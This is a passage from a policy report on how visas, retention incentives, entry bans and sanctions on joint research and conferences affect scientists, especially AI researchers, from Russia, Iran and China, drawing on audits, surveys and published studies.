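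Fellowships for Ukrainians had a clearer purpose, since their funders did not want to weaken Ukraine. The European Union's MSCA4Ukraine programme began with €25 million and about 125 fellows, and a British programme supported about 170. Together they supported about 5% of the 5,542 scholars whom Ukraine's government counted abroad. The others relied on smaller national schemes, ordinary jobs or their Ukrainian salaries.

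Most Russian emigrants, counting all professions, went to countries that had no talent scheme for them. The Russian news outlet The Bell counted 110,000 in Armenia, 80,000 each in Kazakhstan and Israel, 74,000 in Georgia, 48,000 in the United States and 36,000 in Germany, figures reproduced in *Relocation of Russians in 2022–2023 as a Phenomenon in International Relations* (Ponomareva and Arlyapova, 2025). Armenia's economy minister credited the newcomers with more than three percentage points of the country's 12.6% growth in 2022. This is decent evidence that emigrants can strengthen a host country, though a shop or a software business in Yerevan adds little to AI research.

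The Gulf has more to offer an AI researcher. The United Arab Emirates charges no personal income tax, can buy American chips and has a well-funded AI university in Abu Dhabi. By the end of 2022, 19,000 of the Russians who had entered Kazakhstan that September had moved on to the Emirates.

### Paying weapons scientists to stay

In the early 1990s Western governments feared that Russian nuclear, chemical and biological weapons specialists, whose salaries had collapsed, might sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which paid these specialists to do civilian research at home. A similar centre opened in Kyiv.

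GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, reports that senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian earned about $4. In 2000 about 6,500 of them worked on American-funded projects, or between 9% and 22% of the total, depending on the estimate used. Three quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on the projects. The project agreements did not let auditors ask what the scientists did for the rest of the year.

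The centre also needed consent from the governments whose scientists it paid. Four biological institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, and American officials had to rely on the Russian government's word about who had worked on weapons.

By the end of 2017 the Moscow centre had paid grants to 76,000 scientists, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. The grants came to $569 million, or about $7,500 a person. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan in 2015. According to The Astana Times' *ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015*, the centre's director at the time thought Russian officials considered its work in Russia finished. The centre still exists, and *Kazakhstan*, a presentation by its current director (Angelieva, 2025), gives the total as 85,000 scientists.

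The National Research Council judged in *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) that the centre had been good for international security. The best-known attempt to measure its effect is Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), a survey of more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball.

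The gap probably overstates what the grants achieved. Scientists who win foreign grants tend to be better connected and to have more to lose, and the 25% combines rejected applicants with people who never applied. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry kept the survey team out of its institutes, so the sample missed much of the nuclear complex. Ganguli's study of the Soros grants is better evidence that modest payments keep people in science.

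Few outcomes are known. About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated, but *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that nobody knew how many went to countries of concern. Knowledge could also spread without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the programme in 1998 on security grounds.

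When scientists are paid to stay, their state keeps its research capacity. Congressional auditors found that many recipients in a sister programme at the US Department of Energy were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. According to Digges (2008), the programme was in effect helping Russia and Ukraine to train new scientists. A government trying to shrink a rival's AI research would not want this result. The approach also depended on Moscow's cooperation and on scientists being poor, and neither condition holds for Russian AI engineers today.

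### How Russia holds its specialists

Within a week of the invasion, Putin signed a decree to keep IT workers in Russia. It deferred conscription for young employees of accredited IT companies, cut those companies' profit tax to zero until the end of 2024 and subsidised mortgages for their staff. When mobilisation began that September, the defence ministry exempted IT specialists with relevant degrees who worked for accredited companies.

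Money for some of this support is now running out. In October 2026 the government told Rossiyskaya Gazeta, its official newspaper, that the tax breaks would continue in full. The subsidized mortgages, however, may end early. Meduza's *Russian government seeks early end to subsidized mortgages for IT workers* (2026) cites two sources who said the programme would end in December, although an official said nobody had made a final decision. A December end would be four years early, according to the technology news site CNews. The mortgages had already lost much of their value for AI researchers in 2024, when the government excluded Moscow and St Petersburg, where the main laboratories are.

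Companies that build large models may get more. CNews reported in September 2026 that officials were planning tax deductions of up to 20 billion roubles each for developers of "national" and "sovereign" models. The maximum is more than three times the highest estimate of what Sber's newest model cost. The money might pay for chips or salaries, but it gives an individual engineer no direct reason to stay.

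It is hard to tell whether the incentives worked. Wachs found that Russian developers kept leaving between June and November 2022, despite the decree and, from September, the draft exemptions, but more might have left without them. Comparing developers at accredited companies with similar developers at companies that just missed accreditation could help answer the question, but no one seems to have done it. Russia's labour ministry expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by 2030, according to To Vima, which suggests the incentives have not solved the problem.

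Russia's draft exemption was probably the strongest incentive for the men who stayed. It also ties them to their employers, since a man could lose it by resigning to start his own company or by joining one without accreditation. Ukraine used compulsion instead, and its border closure clearly kept men from leaving, since most of the scientists who left were women.

Russia is also training more people. Moscow State University's new AI faculty had 127 applicants for each place, according to RIA Novosti's *Конкурс на факультет искусственного интеллекта МГУ составил 127 человек* (2026), though such ratios are inflated because applicants can apply to several universities. In September 2026 the Mozhaisky Military Space Academy in St Petersburg opened a faculty that will work on AI for finding and recognising targets, according to the state broadcaster Channel One. Its cadets will owe military service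 after they graduate, which should keep them in Russia more reliably than a cheap mortgage would. Science minister Valery Falkov told parliament that every degree programme would include AI modules from 2027, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. General modules for students of subjects such as history and chemistry will help Russia use AI but will produce few researchers.

### Who came back

Ponomareva and Arlyapova write that many Russian emigrants went home in 2023 and 2024. Ponomareva teaches at the Russian foreign ministry's university, but the studies that Kamalov and Sergeeva cite also found that many had returned.

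Kazakhstan's figures help explain why. Of 146,000 Russians who arrived after mobilisation and were apparently still there when officials counted them, only 36,000 had temporary residence permits. The rest had to move on, go home or keep renewing a short stay.

Nobody has published a return rate for AI researchers. The rate is probably lower than for emigrants in general, because AI researchers can easily find work abroad. But an engineer in Almaty with a remote job can go home much more easily than one with a permanent post in Zurich. Western visas may therefore have had little effect on whether people left in 2022 but a large effect on whether they stayed away.

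### Does it weaken the state?

A visa scheme can weaken a rival only if the people who leave matter to its research, and on average they do. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli studied more than 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in top Soviet journals and found that those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed. Something similar happened after 2022. The sociologist Mikhail Sokolov, cited by Re: Russia, calculated that about 30% of the 855 Higher School of Economics staff who had earned bonuses for papers in foreign journals had left, although many of them worked in the humanities.

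The people who matter most to the Russian military are a different group from the academics who have left. Half of the Russian academics whom Novaya Gazeta Europe traced abroad had publicly opposed the war, and few of those would have agreed to design drones. Engineers with security clearances are less free to travel and may well support the war. Emigration has therefore probably hurt Russian science more than weapons development, and it has removed some of the government's critics from the country.

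For emigration to weaken the state, the people who leave also have to be hard to replace. If a seventh of the 1,000 scientists admitted each year under the CRISIS Act were computer scientists, as in Novaya Gazeta Europe's sample, Russia would lose about 140 a year. Before the war it produced about 2,000 AI graduates a year who met employers' standards, enough to replace that many people. But it could not quickly replace those who supervise doctoral students, and losing such supervisors did lasting damage in Germany.

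Emigrants may keep helping colleagues at home, as growth in Iranian-American joint papers and Ukrainian dual affiliations suggests. Russians find this harder. A physicist in Russia told T-invariant that he was effectively cut off from the United States. But researchers in Moscow can read a former colleague's paper the day it is published, so Russia loses less when emigrants join universities than when they join companies that keep their methods secret.

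The answer also depends on where the emigrants would otherwise go. Re: Russia argues that if Western universities shut scientists out, they will leave for China and other Asian countries. Lovakov found no significant rise in moves to China, so by 2024 this was still more a risk than an observed trend.

The host country's gain is easier to see. Kiselev points out that Nebius, the Dutch-based company that came out of Yandex, has signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing, which a company based in Russia could never have done.

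Whether such moves speed up AI as a whole depends partly on how many newcomers add to the research rather than displace other researchers. The Soviet mathematicians mostly displaced others. Borjas and Doran found that Americans working on the same topics became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. AI companies have more room for newcomers because, unlike those mathematics departments, they have been expanding fast.

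The emigrants also gain access to far more computing power. In the production function used earlier, with σ at 1, one more researcher adds about 4.5 times as much output in a country with plenty of compute as in one with 5% as much. Moving AI researchers from Moscow to California therefore probably speeds up AI, though not by much, because only a few hundred are likely to be involved. People who think AI is already advancing too fast to be safe would see that as a drawback, and none of the governments' three aims covers it.

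### People as instruments

A White House official said the 2022 proposal would rob Putin of his "best innovators and best brains" (Business Insider, 2022). Critics can reasonably object that this treats scientists as Putin's property. In philosophy, the objection usually rests on Immanuel Kant's principle that people should never be treated merely as a means to someone else's end.

Scientists are free to refuse a visa, so offering one respects their choices. Kant's rule forbids only treating people *merely* as means. Many Russian scientists wanted to leave and could not, and one who gets a safe job in Boston is no worse off because an official in Washington also hoped to hurt Putin. When Biden made his visa proposal, many academics were calling for governments to punish Russia but not its researchers, according to Research Professional News. Open visas fit that demand much better than the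 bans other governments were introducing.

The reply is convincing for people who take the visa, but less so for those who stay. Since 2015 Russia has arrested at least a dozen physicists for treason, by SLDinfo's count. A law with "countering Russian innovation" in its title gives the security services a reason to suspect anyone who might apply. Sponsors could remove much of that danger by changing the title and keeping the visas.

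Admission rules also show which aim comes first. The CRISIS Act would put applicants through the same checks as refugees but would not require them to be in danger. A missile engineer with a doctorate would qualify even if he had no objection to the government, while a historian facing prison for an anti-war lecture would not.

One scientist had tried to leave, but the United States refused him because he worked at a sanctioned university. He told T-invariant that he would rather Congress dropped the bill than debated it slowly, because he expected the authorities to start detaining people in the meantime.

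## What do bans on entry, joint work and publication achieve?

In 2022, some American officials proposed visas for Russian scientists while other governments and universities excluded them from laboratories, grants and conferences. Such bans are much older than the war. They can depend on a researcher's nationality, employer or field of research, and that choice determines whether a ban mainly affects a state or the people who come from it.

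### Entry bans and screening

The American entry ban is the bluntest of these rules. Congressional Research Service's *Expanded "Travel Ban" to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025) reports that President Trump suspended entry for nationals of 19 countries in June 2025 and extended the ban to 39 countries from January 2026. Iran is under the full ban, which covers every type of visa. The University of Washington tells its students that this includes the F-1 and J-1 visas for students and exchange visitors, but that people already in the country or holding a valid visa should be unaffected. The ban has no end date, according to the American Institute of Physics. It does not cover Russia or China.

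Older American limits are narrower. Since 2012 the United States has refused visas to Iranians seeking to study for a career in Iran's energy sector or in nuclear science. A 2020 proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, a sixth to a quarter of the Chinese students who normally started American graduate courses in science and engineering.

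European governments rely more on screening. Britain requires most foreigners to get a certificate before they start postgraduate study in sensitive subjects, including AI, and since 2021 it has also required one for research jobs in those subjects. It exempts citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and a few other allies. The Netherlands once barred Iranians as a group from certain nuclear courses and sites. Several sued, and in 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the ban was unlawful discrimination.

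Universities also screen informally. T-invariant's *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force* reports that researchers with Skoltech on their CVs now find it extremely difficult to get work in Europe or the United States. Physics and computer science departments in Israel routinely keep these researchers out of work the departments consider sensitive for defence.

### Teaching as an export

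A foreign researcher who has entered the United States may still not be allowed to see everything. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in an office in California. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". An employer has to work through three questions:

1. Is the person a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status? If so, the rule does not apply.
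2. Is the information already public, part of an ordinary university course, or the result of basic research that the laboratory intends to publish? If so, no licence is needed.
3. Would sending the technology to the person's home country require a licence? If so, the employer needs one before sharing it.

Nearly all university research on AI is exempt under the second question, so an Iranian doctoral student can take a course on neural networks and publish a new training method. The rule matters much more at a chip company, where the manufacturing details are secret.

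On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they use no American product. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Some had to choose between their job and their nationality, and Gerald Yin, founder of the equipment maker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship. The department restricted chipmaking equipment on the same day as the licence rule, so nobody can say how much the loss of American staff slowed China's factories.

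### Bans on joint work

The United States is now going further with China than Western governments went with Russia in 2022, when they mostly cut only institutional ties. In a letter dated 8 July 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, said that it would forbid its grant holders to work with organisations on Washington's restricted lists (Hsiao, 2026, *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027*). It planned to apply the ban in the fiscal year that began in October. Until then it had weighed each case separately (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*).

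The ban also covers employees of listed organisations. A senior researcher on an NSF grant may not hold a post at one, take its money or work with its staff on the funded project. Hu (2026) objects in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, that agencies designed the lists for other purposes, such as controlling exports and military purchasing. Export law does exempt published basic research, so the NSF is using the lists to stop work that export rules allow.

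The letter did not specify whether co-writing a paper counts as collaboration. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site summarising a report in *Science*, says the White House budget office has also proposed a wider ban on work with "countries of concern", including Russia and Iran. Such a rule could end most joint research between Iranians and Americans, which grew steadily while Washington restricted almost everything else.

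### Journals and conferences

American officials once treated editing papers from sanctioned countries as a forbidden service. The Treasury reversed that position in 2004, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. This allowed IEEE, an engineering society and major publisher of computing research, to keep reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. A general licence now lets American publishers handle work by Iranian academics, including those at state universities, but not work by Iranian government officials.

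Some journals refused Iranian authors even though the law allowed publication. In 2013 the publisher Elsevier told its American editors and reviewers not to handle papers by employees of the Iranian government. The instruction did not cover universities, but some editors also turned away university authors.

NeurIPS considers papers from unlisted Iranian universities but not from Skoltech, because the licence for Iran does not cover Russian institutes on the Treasury's SDN list. The Treasury has listed several of Russia's main AI institutes. It added AIRI and the Russian Academy of Sciences' AI institute, RAIRI, in August 2024, and the academy's Kharkevich Institute, which studies information transmission, that October, according to Lursoft's *Institute for Information Transmission Problems of the Russian Academy of Sciences* (2024). The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) was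 already on the list.

Conferences have not enforced the rule consistently. Skoltech researchers presented papers at ICML in July 2024, almost two years after the Treasury listed their institute. ICLR seems to have been much stricter in 2026. According to Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, the conference accepted *cadrille*, a paper by Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues, for a talk in January and rejected it on 18 April, after organisers noticed that the authors had done the work at RAIRI. That account relies on a social media post, but the conference's website did list the paper as a talk.

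Reviewers at these conferences do not see authors' names or employers, so a problem may emerge only after acceptance. Researchers also have a reason to leave a sanctioned employer off their papers, which would make affiliation data less reliable for the institutes under sanctions. Other Russian groups publish freely. Yandex Research's *Papers accepted to ICLR 2026*, for example, lists six.

NeurIPS reversed its broader 2026 policy within four days, and its rule is again limited to the SDN list, but the mistake gave Chinese officials a reason to restrict participation themselves. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding trips to the conference and, weeks after NeurIPS apologised, still refused to count its 2026 papers when assessing scientists, according to The Wire China (2026). A Chinese scientist who had helped to run earlier conferences said that many colleagues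 would not submit papers because doing so might look "politically incorrect" at home. The year before, China had presented more papers at the conference than the United States.

### What the studies measured

The best evidence on such restrictions concerns China. In 2018 the United States shortened visas for some Chinese graduate students. Its Justice Department also launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that mostly affected scholars of Chinese descent and ended in 2022.

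*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) uses CVs and publication records in a difference-in-differences design. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and those who came became 4% less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases more of them went to other English-speaking countries, so much of the talent the United States lost went to its allies rather than back to China.

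The same study found that researchers in China cited American science much less but were, on average, no less productive. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive. The study measures the effect of the general rise in tension, so it cannot separate the effects of visa policy from those of investigations or hostility.

The investigations also seem to have hurt American science. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 113,000 scientists after the National Institutes of Health began to investigate foreign ties in 2018. Those who had collaborated with scientists in China became less productive than those who had collaborated with scientists elsewhere abroad, particularly when papers were weighted by impact.

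*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest evidence that such pressure can hurt the other side. It found that Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published lower-quality papers after 2018 and had weaker co-authors. These effects were largest for the most productive researchers. This is compatible with the finding that average productivity in China did not fall, because most Chinese researchers had no American co-authors.

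Fear affects even people who have never been investigated. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin in the United States. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants, and junior faculty to consider leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars ran the survey, so worried people were probably more likely to answer, and many people who think about leaving never do.

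Joint work between the two countries has declined. An analysis cited by The Wire China found that their collaboration in AI peaked in 2019. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) attributes part of the wider decline to a fall in the number of authors with posts in both countries, though pandemic travel limits also contributed. Hu cites a Quincy Institute estimate that joint papers fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024.

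China's total output kept growing, from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, according to *The Securitization of Science* (2026). The study gives the increase as 54%, but the number more than doubled. Papers without foreign co-authors were cited 15% less than the world average in 2018 and about as often as the average by 2025. Chinese papers with foreign co-authors were still cited far more, so even a country of that size loses something by isolation. Russia and Iran have far fewer researchers and much less domestic work to rely on.

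Nobody seems to have made comparable estimates for AI researchers alone, or for the Iranian entry ban.

### Knowledge that travels in people

The argument for bans starts with the fact that some knowledge is hard to write down and moves with the people who have it. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied designs for uranium centrifuges and took them home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Screening people for work on centrifuges would have been worthwhile even if it had caused great inconvenience.

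Excluding researchers can also send their knowledge abroad. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected he was a communist. The United States held him for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme.

Most university research on AI is public, and companies with valuable secrets can choose whom to trust with them, so excluding a country's students from universities protects little. The 2022 chip rule, by contrast, covered hands-on knowledge that chipmakers cannot get from published research.

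Military use is a better argument for banning institutions. MIPT has a centre for research on drone swarms, and the defence ministry has recognised MIPT's work for the military, so a joint project there could easily help the war effort. ZN.UA, a Ukrainian news site, alleges that Russian scientists with access to Western laboratories pass what they learn to Raduga, a cruise-missile design bureau. Ukraine has an interest in the strictest possible isolation, but the risk is plausible for people who work next to weapons designers.

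The evidence against other listed institutes is thinner. The U.S. Treasury's *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action* says that AIRI had developed neural networks "related to unmanned vehicles", which could include civilian vehicles such as driverless tractors. Its only specific point against RAIRI is that a leading researcher had spoken about robots at a military forum. The U.S. government may have evidence that it has not published.

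### Who can escape a ban

Bans differ in whether a researcher can do anything to escape them.

| Rule | What triggers it | How a researcher can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| US entry ban, 2026 | Nationality | Acquire another nationality |
| US limits on Chinese students, 2020 | Ties to certain universities | Hardly, if the tie is an old degree |
| British screening | Nationality and subject | Pass the check or change subject |
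| Deemed exports | Nationality and secrecy of the technology | Gain permanent residence or do open research |
| SDN rule at conferences, NSF ban | Employer | Change employer |

A ban on an institution can give its staff a strong reason to leave, as Skoltech shows. T-invariant traced 358 people who worked there in 2020–2021. By 2026, only 141 still had a Skoltech affiliation alone, while 121 had moved to foreign institutions. Of the 307 Russians in the group, 84 (27%) had gone abroad, a far higher share than among Russian researchers in general. Skoltech's staff were unusually well connected, though, so many might have left anyway. Another 63 people had moved to other organisations in Russia, where most could presumably publish again with no loss to the country.

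The listing can draw researchers away from Skoltech only while other countries accept them. T-invariant's observation that leaving has become far harder suggests that this acceptance is ending. If Western employers permanently hold a past job at Skoltech against applicants, its remaining researchers have little reason to leave an institute whose new strategy centres on AI, robotics and drones.

The ban also redirected Skoltech's partnerships. It had 54 international agreements in 2021 and 31 in April 2026. Of those 31, none are with Western institutions and 17 are with Chinese universities. None of the 17 universities is in the top 100 of the two best-known world rankings, so the new partners are probably weaker research collaborators than the old ones. Konaev predicted in *Fortune* in March 2022 that Huawei would find it easier to recruit Russian AI engineers. Moves to China did not rise,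 but this does not disprove the prediction, because Huawei could hire the engineers in Moscow.

Entry bans on nationals do the most to keep talent inside a sanctioned state, and they apply to the state's critics as well as to people who work for it. Baha'is, already shut out of Iran's universities, now cannot get American student visas either. The June 2025 version of the American ban exempted persecuted Iranian minorities, but only if they were applying to immigrate. Emigrants who cannot easily travel also lose contacts. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the effort of getting an American visa.

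Under a narrower policy, governments would refuse joint projects with institutes that do military work, publish the evidence against those institutes, and stop treating researchers as suspect once they leave. The Russian evidence favours this over a ban on nationals, because the narrower policy would put pressure on the institutes without making it harder for researchers to leave. It would still miss scientists who move to an unlisted laboratory and continue the same weapons work, so governments would have to look at projects as well as employers.
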